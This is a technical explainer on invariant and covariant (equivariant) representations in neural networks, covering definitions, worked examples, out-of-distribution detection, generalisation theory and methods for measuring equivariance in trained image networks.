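# Invariant and Covariant Representations: When a Network Should Ignore a Transformation and When It Should Register It

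## What invariance and covariance mean

A neural network that processes images turns the pixels of a photograph into a list of numbers, called a representation, which its later steps use. A representation is *invariant* to a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of colour, if it stays the same when the input undergoes that transformation. It is *covariant* if it changes in a predictable way. Most machine-learning researchers call covariance "equivariance".

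Suppose you turn a photograph of a cup by 90 degrees. A network with a rotation-invariant representation computes the same numbers for both pictures, so the numbers can indicate a cup but not which way up it is. With a covariant representation, the numbers change in a way that corresponds to the quarter turn, so they can indicate both the cup and its new angle. Which is better depends on the task. An invariant representation is enough to sort cups from plates, but steering a robot hand to the handle requires knowing the angle.

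### The two definitions

Write x for the input, g for the transformation, gx for the transformed input and f for the network, or for the part of it up to some layer. Invariance means that for every input x

f(gx) = f(x).

Covariance means that there is a map g′ on representations such that for every x

f(gx) = g′f(x).

The map g′ is the *induced action* of g. According to the equation, transforming the picture and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding the picture and then transforming the code. Since g works on pixels and g′ on the network's numbers, the two can look different. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) gives the example of the "histogram of oriented gradients", an encoding from before deep networks became dominant. This encoding divides a picture into cells and records how strongly edges run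 in each direction within each cell. Mirroring the picture left to right swaps the cells on the two sides and, within each cell, swaps the values for left-leaning and right-leaning edges. This rearrangement is g′, and it is the same for every picture.

If g′ is the identity, the map that changes nothing, the second equation becomes the first. Invariance is therefore a special case of covariance, as Cohen and Welling (2016) point out in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*. Researchers still often contrast the two terms. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) explains that they do so to stress that information about the transformation can still be retrieved from a covariant representation. From here on, "covariant" refers only to cases where g′ is not the identity.

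### A point in the plane

A simple example of invariance needs no network. Let the input be the point (3, 4), and let the transformations be rotations about the origin. The point's distance from the origin is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A quarter turn anticlockwise takes the point to (−4, 3), which is also at distance 5. Every other rotation gives the same distance, so distance from the origin is invariant under rotation.

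The coordinates do change, by a fixed rule. A rotation by an angle α takes (x, y) to

(x cos α − y sin α, x sin α + y cos α),

whichever point it starts from. The coordinates are covariant, and g′ is this formula.

The coordinates determine the length, but not vice versa, because every point on the circle of radius 5 has length 5. This circle is the point's *orbit*, the set of all points that the transformations can move it to. An invariant representation has the same value everywhere on an orbit, so it cannot encode where on the orbit a point lies.

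How much information the network loses along with the position depends on how it becomes invariant. One simple method is to average over the orbit, which *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (Mallat, 2016) examines for shifts of an image. Averaging over small shifts blurs away fine detail, and averaging over all shifts "eliminates nearly all information", leaving one number, the image's total brightness. The length of a point is a far better invariant because it separates every orbit from every other.

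A network can also be covariant to some members of a family of transformations and invariant to others. Suppose it represents (x, y) as (x² − y², 2xy), a point at twice the original angle. Rotating the input by α rotates this representation by 2α, so most rotations change it, but a half turn of the input rotates it through a full circle and leaves it unchanged. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, describes the same effect for colour. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, and a representation that contains only the component going round twice per turn of the wheel cannot distinguish hues 180 degrees apart.

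### When an induced action exists

A representation that keeps only the first coordinate of the point is neither invariant nor covariant. The points (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have the representation 3. A quarter turn takes them to (−4, 3) and (4, 3), whose representations are −4 and 4. The representation changes, so it is not invariant. Covariance would require a map g′ that sends 3 to both −4 and 4, but a map sends each input to only one output.

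Sun states the general condition. An induced action exists exactly when inputs that share a representation still share one after the transformation:

if f(x₁) = f(x₂), then f(gx₁) = f(gx₂).

Cohen and Welling give the example of a network that maps two pictures of a face to the same vector. If the network is covariant to rotation, it must also map the two rotated pictures to the same vector. When this condition holds for a whole family of transformations, the induced actions automatically combine as the transformations do, so the action for 30 degrees followed by the action for 60 is the action for 90.

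For linear maps, an induced action exists exactly when one block of the transformation's matrix is zero. If the encoder keeps a part u of the input and discards the rest, v, the transformation turns the kept part into Au + Cv, and C is the block that must be zero. The new value of the kept part then doesn't depend on what was discarded. In the example, C is −sin α, which is zero only for no turn and for a half turn. (A half turn changes the sign of the first coordinate, so g′ is multiplication by −1.) As long as this condition holds, there is no limit on how much an encoder can discard. Even a constant encoder, which gives the same output for every input, satisfies it, though such an encoder is useless.

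Trained networks meet the condition only roughly. Sun took four vision networks with fixed weights and counted two images as equal if their outputs were closer than those of 99% of random pairs. Sun then applied the same change to both images in each equal pair. After a hue rotation, 25 to 46% of the pairs still counted as equal. After heat diffusion, a kind of blurring, 58 to 82% did, compared with the 1% expected by chance in either case. Part of the loss may come from the cutoff itself, since a small change in the outputs can move a pair from just inside it to just outside. Even so, an exact g′ looks unlikely for these networks, and any g′ fitted to them is an approximation.

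### Why the bare definition is too weak

One large class of encoders always passes the test: those that never give two inputs the same representation. They have no shared representations to pull apart. Shakerinava, Mondal and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Transformation Coding*, draw the awkward conclusion that any such encoder is covariant to every group of transformations whatsoever. (A group is a family of transformations, like the rotations, in which any two combine into a third and each one has an inverse.) The induced action is

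g′ = f g f⁻¹.

Read from right to left, the formula decodes the representation back into the input, transforms the input, and encodes the result.

A losslessly compressed image file is "covariant" to rotation only in this weak sense, because different pictures always produce different files. The only general way to get from the file of the upright cup to the file of the turned cup is to decompress the picture, rotate it and compress it again. The file holds all the information about the angle, but in a form that a later step can hardly use.

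Lenc and Vedaldi noticed this problem in 2014 and added two requirements. The map g′ should be simple, for example linear, because the next step is often a linear classifier or another layer of linear filters. The same g′ should also work for all images. Either requirement alone is weak, since the complicated map f g f⁻¹ already works for all images, and for any one image with a non-zero representation some linear map takes f(x) to f(gx). Requiring a single linear map to do this for every image does constrain f. Other researchers go further and fix g′ in advance.

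Not everyone requires g′ to be simple. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* treats covariance as having no value in itself. On this view, the representation only has to contain enough information to reconstruct the transformed image, and g′ can be arbitrarily complicated. The disagreement is partly about what will use the representation, since a large network trained on top of it can undo complexity that a linear classifier cannot. The stricter definition is more useful for methods that compare f(gx) with a prediction g′f(x), because they need a g′ that can be written down or fitted.

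### The words

"Covariant" is the older term in several fields. Physicists call an equation covariant if it transforms by a fixed rule when the observer changes coordinates. In invariant theory, a branch of algebra, a covariant is a polynomial map that satisfies f(gx) = g′f(x). In machine learning, Mallat writes that deep convolutional networks are "covariant to translations", and Lenc and Vedaldi mention that image-feature detectors with this property are also called "co-variant".

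Tony Lindeberg, who works on models of vision, is probably the most persistent user of the term "covariance" today. His 2025 paper *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* uses it as the main term and mentions that some of the literature uses "equivariance" instead. Lindeberg studies the receptive field, which is the patch of the image to which a cell or filter responds, together with its pattern of sensitivity. When an observer moves closer to an object, the response of any one filter changes and no longer directly matches its earlier response. In a family of filters of many sizes, however, the response of a small filter in the far view matches that of a larger filter in the near view, so the covariance is a property of the family rather than of any single filter.

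Covariance in this sense is easy to confuse with statistical covariance and covariate shift. Statistical covariance measures how much two variables vary together, and a covariance matrix collects these values for many variables. Both senses of covariance appear in *An axiomatic theory of spatial and spatio-temporal receptive fields* (Lindeberg, 2026), which describes receptive fields that are covariant under changes of view and whose shape depends on a covariance matrix. Some methods for training representations also include a "covariance" penalty, which is the statistical kind and has nothing to do with transformations. Covariate shift is a change in which values of the input variables, or covariates, occur while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs has to work at night.

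### An early argument for covariance

In 2011 the usual aim for vision networks was invariance. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image and then subsamples, for instance by keeping only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, which discards its exact position. In *Transforming Auto-encoders*, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011) called such networks "misguided in what they are trying to achieve". To recognise whose face it is, they argued, a network needs the precise spatial relation between nose and mouth, but several rounds of subsampling leave both positions too vague. In undated lecture notes at the University of Toronto, Hinton also called invariance to small changes of viewpoint "a silly goal".

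Their alternative was the "capsule", a group of units that outputs the probability that a certain part, such as a mouth, is present, along with the part's pose (position, orientation, size). The probability should be invariant and the pose covariant. The mouth capsule's pose, combined with a learned relation between mouths and faces, predicts the pose of the whole face, and the nose capsule gives a second prediction. If the predictions agree, the parts are in the right arrangement and a face is present. The network's weights store the relation between mouth and face, which is the same from every viewpoint, while its activity represents the poses, which change with the viewpoint.

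Hinton and colleagues trained capsules by giving the network an image, a known shift and the shifted image as the target. Each capsule computed a position, the network added the shift to it, and a second set of units drew that capsule's share of the output at the new position. The output matches the target only if the computed position follows the actual one. With 30 capsules and images of handwritten digits, the computed positions changed by the right amount when the digit moved, except near the edge of a capsule's range.

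That experiment shows that a network can learn covariant outputs, but it did not test whether they improve recognition. Cohen and Welling repeated the argument for covariance in 2016, reasoning that one cannot tell from invariant features whether they are in the right spatial arrangement. Invariance has nonetheless remained the main training aim. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the principle behind many successful ways of training on unlabelled images, with a growing body of work that adds covariance to it.

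### Built in or learned

Mallat's remark that convolutional networks are covariant is compatible with the complaint of 2011 because the two concern different parts of the network. The convolutions are covariant to shifts. If the image moves three pixels to the right, so does the map of filter responses, apart from effects at the border. The subsampling then blurs the position.

A plain convolution is not covariant under rotation, because an upright filter responds differently to a turned image. To fix this, Cohen and Welling applied each filter in four copies, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. When the image is turned by 90 degrees, each of the four response maps also turns and moves to the next of the four slots. So g′ turns the maps and cycles the slots, and this rule is known in advance and exact before any training. As with Lindeberg's filters, the maps are covariant only as a set.

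Lee and colleagues call this kind of covariance "hard" and contrast it with "soft" covariance, which is encouraged by a penalty during training. Their own method uses soft covariance. The network represents an image as a grid of vectors, one per patch. For a quarter turn, g′ rearranges the positions in the grid, and the penalty grows with the mismatch between the rearranged grid and the grid that the network computes from the turned image. Shakerinava and colleagues' method does not require knowing g. It applies the same unknown transformation to two inputs and penalises any change in the distance between their representations. The only maps that preserve all distances in ordinary space are rotations, reflections and shifts, so training pushes g′ towards one of these.

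A network can also become covariant without being designed to. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) distinguishes two ways this can happen in ordinary training: single features that become invariant, and groups of features that exchange values when the input changes. Invariance formally counts as covariance, so a network that has discarded the transformation can still score high on a measure of covariance.

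Some transformations, such as cropping, fit the scheme badly. A crop removes part of the image, and no inverse can restore it, so there is no well-defined transformation from one crop of a photograph to a different one. Lee and colleagues therefore leave cropping out of their covariance penalty.

### Training with pairs and scoring a detector

Crops matter because they are among the most common *augmentations*, which are transformed copies of training examples. In ordinary supervised training, an augmented copy keeps the original's label. A cropped or recoloured image of a cup is still labelled "cup", so the network learns to ignore those changes.

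*Contrastive learning* uses augmentations without labels. The network receives an image (the anchor), a partner that should have a similar representation (the positive) and a number of others that should not (the negatives). Usually the positive is another augmented copy of the same photograph, and the negatives come from other photographs. With s(a, b) for the similarity of two representations, commonly the cosine of the angle between them divided by a constant, a standard loss for anchor a, positive p and negatives n is

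−log [ exp s(a, p) / (exp s(a, p) + Σ exp s(a, n)) ].

The loss falls as the positive moves closer to the anchor and the negatives move away, so the choice of pairs determines what the network learns to ignore. If a rotated copy is the positive, training pushes the network towards invariance to rotation. If the rotated copy is a negative, the network has to register the rotation, but the loss doesn't require the representation to change in a simple or predictable way, so the result may not be covariant in the useful sense.

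Researchers often judge a representation by *linear evaluation*, in which they freeze it, train a linear classifier on it and report the accuracy. This measures how easily the labels can be read off, not covariance. In Sun's example, the input is (u, v), the encoder keeps only u, and the label is u, so accuracy is perfect. If the transformation swaps u and v, the new label is the original v, which the original input's representation doesn't contain.

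*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A detector scores each input by how unfamiliar it is. The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. Suppose two familiar images score 0.1 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.9. The unfamiliar image scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector reaches 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give familiar inputs higher scores than unfamiliar ones. Computing the AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

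Some unfamiliar inputs are familiar ones after a *shifting transformation*, such as a photograph of a street turned upside down. If the representation is invariant to that rotation, every score computed from it is the same for both versions of the photograph, so the AUROC for telling upside-down photographs from upright ones is exactly 0.5.

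## What the mathematics says about keeping or discarding a transformation

An invariant map sends every input in an orbit to the same point, so no later step can recover which input produced it. This is why a larger detector or more training examples cannot help in cases like the upside-down street photograph.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) derive a lower bound on an invariant classifier's error in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*. An invariant classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label, so it does best by choosing the most probable label and misclassifying the inputs with other labels. Their smallest example has four inputs in two orbits. In one orbit, the inputs have probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 and different labels, so the classifier misclassifies inputs with a total probability of at least 0.3. In the other orbit, the labels agree, so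 it can classify both inputs correctly. Its error is therefore at least 0.3, whatever its architecture or training.

For a detector, the labels are "familiar" and "unfamiliar". If half the photographs in a test are upright and the other half are the same photographs upside down, an invariant detector has an error of at least 50%. If only 1% are upside down, the minimum error is 1%, which a useless detector can achieve by calling everything familiar. The invariant detector's AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

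Wang, Zhu and colleagues also sort a model's symmetries by what they do to the data. In a network that reads handwritten digits, invariance to half turns is "correct" for a 0, which is still a 0 when turned, and "incorrect" for a 6, which then looks like a 9. It is "extrinsic" for a 4, because the turned digit is a shape that never occurs in the data. Only incorrect symmetries count towards the bound. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) conjectured that extrinsic ones may even help a network learn, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues later proved that they can also do harm. The extrinsic case matters most for a detector, which should flag shapes that never occur in familiar data but can miss them because of a symmetry that would be harmless in a classifier.

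### When invariance costs nothing

The argument for invariance starts from the best possible detector. Write p for the probability density of familiar inputs and q for that of unfamiliar ones. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no detector catches more unfamiliar inputs at a given rate of false alarms than one that scores by the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x). Now suppose that the transformations leave both distributions unchanged, so that p(gx) = p(x) and q(gx) = q(x). Then

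q(gx)/p(gx) = q(x)/p(x),

and the best score is itself invariant. A representation that discards the position on the orbit loses nothing, and a training experiment on images of textures bears this out. The representation does have to keep different orbits apart, which some invariant features fail to do, including some that describe molecules only by distances between atoms.

To see what happens without the symmetry, describe each input by its orbit o and its pose a, meaning its position on the orbit. The likelihood ratio splits into two factors:

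q(x)/p(x) = [q(o)/p(o)] × [q(a|o)/p(a|o)].

An invariant detector can use only the first factor. The second factor equals 1 whenever familiar and unfamiliar inputs are distributed in the same way over the poses of an orbit, so the argument doesn't require all poses to be equally likely. If photographs of cats and dogs are upright equally often, a detector of dogs among cats can ignore rotation, even though some angles are more common than others. The argument fails when the usual poses differ, for example when familiar objects stand upright and unfamiliar ones have fallen over.

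The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over unfamiliar inputs, measures how distinguishable the two distributions are. It is the sum of a part for the orbits and a part for the poses within them, and an invariant map loses exactly the second part. This is a case of a lemma that *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (Beck and Ochs, 2025) takes from earlier work. By that lemma, no map can increase the divergence, and a map preserves all of it if the density ratio depends only on the map's output.

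Preferred poses are common. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) devised a test for them in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*. They leave half of a dataset as it is, apply random transformations to the other half and train a small network to tell the halves apart. If the data have no preferred pose, the network's accuracy on new inputs stays at 50%. For handwritten digits and quarter turns, the highest possible accuracy is 87.5%, because one in four random turns is by zero degrees, which leaves an eighth of all the digits looking like originals. The network reached 86.9%. With arbitrary 3D rotations, it reached 93.9% on ModelNet40, a set of computer models of everyday objects, and 98.3% on QM9, a set of small molecules. Each of these networks in effect detects rotated inputs, and with an invariant representation each would have stayed at 50%.

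### An example with one angle

Suppose a camera watches parts on a conveyor belt. The angles of familiar parts, in units of their standard deviation, follow the normal distribution N(0, 1). Those of unfamiliar parts follow N(3, 1), and nothing else differs. If one unit is 10 degrees, the unfamiliar parts lie 30 degrees askew on average. (The example ignores the fact that angles wrap round after a full circle.)

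A representation that drops the angle gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the representation keeps the angle, a detector that does not know which way unfamiliar parts will turn can score by |angle|. Draw a familiar angle A and an unfamiliar angle B. The detector ranks them correctly if B² − A², which is (B − A)(B + A), is positive. Both factors follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 2, and they are independent because A and B have equal variances. Each is positive with probability p = Φ(3/√2) = 0.983, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The product is positive if both factors are positive or both are negative, so the AUROC is

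p² + (1 − p)² ≈ 0.967.

A detector that knew the direction of the turn could score by the angle itself and reach 0.983, so not knowing it costs little.

Not knowing which property will be abnormal lowers the AUROC far more. Suppose we add 99 coordinates for other properties, such as brightness and size, each following N(0, 1) for both familiar and unfamiliar parts, and score each part by the squared length of the whole vector. Familiar parts then have a mean score of 100 and a variance of 200. Unfamiliar parts have a mean of 100 + 3² = 109 and a variance of 200 + 4 × 3² = 236. The difference between an unfamiliar and a familiar score has mean 9 and standard deviation √436 ≈ 20.9, so the normal approximation gives an AUROC of Φ(9/20.9) ≈ 0.67. With 9,999 irrelevant coordinates, the AUROC is about 0.52.

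Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that, in this model, the detector's advantage over guessing at a fixed rate of false alarms shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. They found the same pattern in a small medical dataset. A detector trained only on healthy people was used to identify people with diabetes by their distance from the healthy ones. It improved as they added the four most relevant measurements and got worse with each of the remaining four. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) concludes that a detector should use the smallest set of attributes that includes the abnormal one.

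The information about the angle is still there after the extra coordinates are added. A detector that scored only the first coordinate would still reach 0.967, and one that scored by the largest single coordinate would reach about 0.75. The difficulty is choosing a score without knowing what the anomalies will look like. In experiments with images, Reiss and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on labelled anomalies did notably better than a distance score on the same representation.

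Covariance to a transformation therefore makes anomalies in that transformation easier to detect, but makes other anomalies harder to detect. By the same calculation, if the one abnormal property is a part's shape and the other 99 describe its pose and lighting, making the representation invariant to pose and lighting raises the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.967. A covariant representation with a known g′ is more useful than one that merely contains the angle somewhere, because g′ shows which numbers change with the pose, so a detector can score them separately.

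### Matching the symmetry of a task

Most theorems about symmetry concern prediction rather than detection. They are about whether a model learns more from limited data if its symmetry matches that of the task. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) gave the first proof of a strictly positive benefit.

They start from an average. For a predictor f, transform the input by g, apply f, undo the transformation on the output, and average the results over all g with equal weight. The outcome, Qf, is covariant. The remainder f⊥ = f − Qf is the part of the predictor that violates the symmetry. For a target Y and the squared error, they prove that

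(error of f) − (error of Qf) = average of |f⊥(X)|².

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem in which the covariant functions are at right angles to the remainders. It assumes that the target is covariant, apart from independent noise with mean zero, and that the transformations leave the distribution of inputs unchanged. The group of transformations must also be compact, which is true of rotations but not of shifts of unlimited size.

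For linear least squares with normally distributed inputs, the gain has a simple formula. With n examples, d inputs, noise variance σ² and n > d + 1, averaging reduces the expected error by

σ²m/(n − d − 1),

where m is the number of dimensions of predictors that the symmetry rules out. Take d = 10, n = 31 and σ² = 1. Ordinary least squares has an error of 10/20 = 0.5 on top of the noise. If the target stays the same under any reordering of the ten inputs, all ten weights must be equal, so m = 9 and averaging removes 0.45 of the 0.5. If the target only stays the same when one input changes sign, m = 1 and the gain is 0.05. With 1,011 examples the larger gain falls to 0.009, since the data by then reveal the symmetry almost by themselves.

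The formula for covariance is similar. A linear map from the plane to itself has four free numbers, while one that is covariant to rotations has two, one for the angle of rotation and one for the change of scale, so using the symmetry halves the error from noise. Requiring invariance to all rotations instead would leave only the linear map that sends every point to zero. The theorem therefore supports building in whichever property the target has.

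The assumption about the inputs often fails because many datasets have preferred poses. In a small example, the inputs are u and v, the transformation flips the sign of v, and the target is u, which is invariant. In the data, v always equals u, so least squares does not have a unique solution. The solution with the smallest weights is (u + v)/2, which is correct on every input that occurs. Averaging it over the flip removes v and leaves u/2, which is half the target.

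Lawrence and colleagues prove results of this kind for linear regression. If the target is invariant but the inputs have a preferred pose, averaging a trained predictor over all transformations can increase its error without limit. Training on augmented data is safer. Without regularisation, it always helps when there are more examples than input variables. It can still do harm when there are more input variables than examples, which is closer to the situation of large neural networks. This happens when features that change under the transformation correlate strongly with the invariant ones, because augmentation makes the changing features unusable.

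Beck and Ochs avoid the problem by averaging only over the poses that the data contain. In the small example, the flipped input (u, −u) never occurs, so the average does not change the correct prediction. They prove that this averaging cannot increase the expected error if the target is covariant and the loss is convex and respects the symmetry. Their theorem also covers non-compact groups, such as shifts and changes of scale.

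They also derive an upper bound on the test error, made up of the training error and a penalty that grows with the divergence between two distributions over networks, one chosen before training and one after. By the lemma about maps and divergence, averaging cannot increase this penalty. In their experiments, covariant networks had tighter bounds than ordinary ones on all eight tasks, but the bounds are loose. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the bound was 96% and the actual error 72%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the bound was 133%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%. A tighter bound is also weak evidence of a better network, since in a test with rotated ModelNet objects the divergence fell by 89% and the error by only 2%.

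In experiments by Lawrence and colleagues, training with random rotations reduced accuracy on the original ModelNet40 test objects from 78% to 62%, but roughly halved the error in predicting the dipole moments of small molecules, which are vectors that rotate with the molecule. The molecules also have preferred orientations. The likely reason for the difference is that an object's orientation in ModelNet40 helps to identify its class, while a molecule's orientation carries almost no information about the quantities to predict. Lawrence and colleagues also suspect that symmetry is useful at a smaller scale. Their test for preferred poses reached only 66% on small neighbourhoods of atoms from QM9, compared with 98% on whole molecules.

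Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, look for a predictor that works on every transformed version of the data, without assuming that training and test data come from the same distribution. If the transformations are linear, as rotations and shifts of an image are, and the predictor begins with a linear layer, their upper bound on the number of examples needed is no larger than the standard one for untransformed data. The guarantee assumes that the transformations leave the labels unchanged, so it does not apply to a detector of upside-down photographs, where turning the image over changes the label.

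### Why predicting a rotation can teach classes

A network can learn to register rotations by training to predict whether each image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with the turn chosen at random. Such networks also learn features that are useful for recognising objects, although they never receive a class label. This is puzzling because the turn has nothing to do with the class.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning*, attribute it to "explaining away", an effect in which two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is known. Rain and potholes may be unrelated, but if a car has crashed on a dry day, a pothole becomes a likelier cause. Here the turned picture is the common effect of the class and the turn. Anyone who recognises a cup knows which way up it belongs, and can work out the turn from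 that. With A for the turn, C for the class, Z for the representation and H for the remaining uncertainty, they show that almost always

H(A | Z) − H(A | Z, C) > 0.

Knowing the class reduces the uncertainty about the turn, so training on the turn rewards the network for extracting the class.

A toy model from the same paper shows when the effect vanishes. Let A and the class C each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the network receive only X = A + λC. With λ = 1, X equals 1 half of the time. A could then be either value, and knowing C determines which, so the class provides half a bit of information about A on average. With λ = 2, the four combinations give four different sums, so X alone determines A and the class adds no information. Similarly, registering a rotation would not guarantee useful features if the angle were printed in the corner of each picture, because a network could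 predict every angle perfectly and learn nothing about objects.

Wang, Hu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 to predict one of seven transformations, then tested how well a linear classifier could identify the image class from the learned representations. An untrained network gave 34% accuracy. Training on quarter turns or upside-down flips raised this above 60%, while the other five transformations gave little improvement. Conversion to grey helped little because the networks learned to recognise it almost perfectly without needing the class. Left–right flips failed for the opposite reason. They stayed hard to recognise, and knowing the class hardly helped, presumably because a mirrored cat still looks like an ordinary cat. In a more direct test, removing class information from the representation during training made the network worse at predicting quarter turns.

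In this theory, "equivariance" means only that the representation contains information about the rotation, which is weaker than having a simple g′. Stricter forms of equivariance did better in the same experiments. With mild augmentation, a standard network trained to predict rotations reached 57% in linear evaluation. Training that enforced a definite g′ reached 65%, and a network with rotation covariance built in reached 83%. The theory does not predict the size of these gains.

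Later work studies the problem with natural pairs, such as successive video frames, where nobody chose the transformation. Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues argue in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) that if a method cannot model how the two frames differ, the network can reduce its error by discarding the features that vary. They added a variable that represents the difference between the frames. Their networks then kept information about objects' acceleration that other methods lost, with no loss of classification accuracy.

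### Exact theorems and approximate networks

These theorems mostly assume exact symmetries, but trained networks have approximate ones, and even a close approximation can behave very differently. Suppose that training has shrunk the angle of the conveyor-belt parts to a hundredth of its size, so that the representation is almost invariant. Scored alone, the shrunken angle still gives an AUROC of 0.967, because rescaling does not change the order of the scores. But it contributes negligibly to the squared length of all 100 coordinates, which gives an AUROC of 0.50. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation on familiar parts raises this to 0.67. The orbit argument proves that an invariant network cannot detect the turn, but whether a nearly invariant one can depends on the detector and the noise.

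Elesedy and Zaidi's equation has a similar limitation. It holds for any predictor, including neural networks, but it does not determine how large f⊥ is after training. If ordinary training removes most of f⊥, building in the symmetry adds little. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) gives some reason to expect that training does this, because in the two learning problems it studies, the predictors with the lowest possible loss have the symmetries of the data. But training may not reach such a solution, and real data seldom have exact symmetries. Elesedy and Zaidi also left open whether the best network for a symmetric target has to be symmetric in every layer or only in its final output.

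Some newer theory allows for approximate symmetry. *Aligning Network Equivariance with Data Symmetry* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error in image restoration. One part of the bound comes from the pixel grid and the asymmetry of the data, and another comes from the network's departure from covariance. Reducing that departure lowers the bound if everything else stays the same, but it may not reduce the actual error. Applying any of these results to a particular network requires measuring how far it is from invariance or covariance.

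## How the two properties are measured in trained networks

To test a network for invariance, researchers can transform an input, encode both versions and compare the two representations. Covariance also involves the induced action g′, which isn't known in advance for an ordinary trained network. Researchers either fit g′ to examples, assume its form, or use a test that works without it. The same network can look covariant in one test and not in another.

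### Fitting the induced action

Lenc and Vedaldi fitted g′ in 2014. They encoded many images and their transformed copies with a fixed network, then looked for the matrix A and the vector b that minimise

(1/n) Σ ℓ( f(gxᵢ), A f(xᵢ) + b ) + λR(A),

where ℓ is a distance and R is a penalty that keeps A simple. The error that remains on new images is the covariance error, with A f(x) + b in the place of g′f(x).

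The penalty is important because A is so large. For a small grid of cells from the histogram of oriented gradients, A had a million entries, and there were only 1,000 training images. Without a penalty, the fit was poor on new images. Limiting each row of A to five non-zero entries improved it greatly. A half turn only rearranges the values of this encoding, so an exact g′ exists, but only the sparse fit found it. A large remaining error can therefore mean that the fit failed, even though a simple g′ exists.

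Since a distance between two long lists of numbers is hard to interpret, Lenc and Vedaldi also checked whether the fitted map restores a network's accuracy. They ran turned photographs through the first few layers of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, applied a linear map fitted to undo the turn, and passed the result to the remaining layers. Without the map, AlexNet misclassified 43% of upright photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 75% of photographs turned by 90 degrees. Applying the map after the first convolutional layer reduced the error on turned photographs to 44%, but applying it after the fifth reduced the error only to 53%. A linear g′ therefore describes the early layers well and the late ones less well.

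The error for mirrored photographs was 44% without any correction, and a fitted map did not help because the network was already almost invariant to mirroring. In the fifth layer, 255 of the 256 channels (each the map of responses from one filter) were approximately invariant to mirroring, but only 56 were to a quarter turn.

The two ways of scoring a fitted map can disagree. From the third layer onwards, maps fitted to reproduce the features matched them more closely than maps fitted to restore the classification, but led to more classification errors. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) lists other drawbacks of the method: it covers only affine maps (linear maps plus a constant), needs a separate optimisation, and is not simple to interpret.

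### Dividing by the size of the change

A network can achieve a small covariance error by hardly responding to the transformation. Bhardwaj, McClinton and colleagues (2023), in *Steerable Equivariant Representation Learning*, therefore divide the error by the distance that the representation moves. They adapted the ratio from a 2015 measure by Jayaraman and Grauman:

ρ = ‖M(f(x)) − f(gx)‖ / ‖f(gx) − f(x)‖.

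M is the fitted version of g′. Suppose f(x) = (1, 0), f(gx) = (0.6, 0.8), and M predicts (0.5, 0.8). The prediction is off by 0.1, and the representation moved by √(0.4² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.894, so ρ ≈ 0.1/0.894 ≈ 0.11.

For a nearly invariant encoder with f(gx) = (1, 0.01) and the prediction (1, 0), the error is only 0.01, but the representation also moved by only 0.01, so ρ = 1. Ranking by the numerator alone would put this encoder above the first one, and a constant encoder above both, because a constant encoder's output never changes and the prediction is always exactly right. For a constant encoder, ρ is 0/0, which is undefined. A map that always predicts no change gives ρ = 1, so 1 is the baseline, and a higher value means that M is worse than predicting no change.

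The ratio has a weakness too, because it ignores how large the movement is. If M had predicted (1, 0.0099) for the nearly invariant encoder, ρ would have been 0.01, an excellent score, even though a distance-based detector might miss the movement. The shrunken angle of the conveyor-belt parts was such a case. It makes sense to report the denominator as well, relative to the usual distance between two different images.

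Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted such maps to a standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. They found ρ = 0.982 for crops and 0.983 for colour changes, hardly better than predicting no change. A network trained to lower ρ reached 0.47 and 0.66. The form of M may partly explain the high values. M ends in a single layer that takes f(x) concatenated with the transformation's parameters. If this layer is linear, it can add a vector that depends on the parameters, but it cannot rotate the representation by an angle that depends on them.

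### Averaging over an orbit

A test for invariance alone needs no fitted map. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, introduced a measure called G-EED, for "G-empirical equivariance deviation", where G is the group of transformations. To compute it for a hidden representation, encode every version of an image in its orbit and take their average, f̄(x). Then measure how far the versions lie from this average, and divide by D, the average distance between the representations of different images:

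G-EED = (1/D) × average over x and g of ‖f(gx) − f̄(x)‖.

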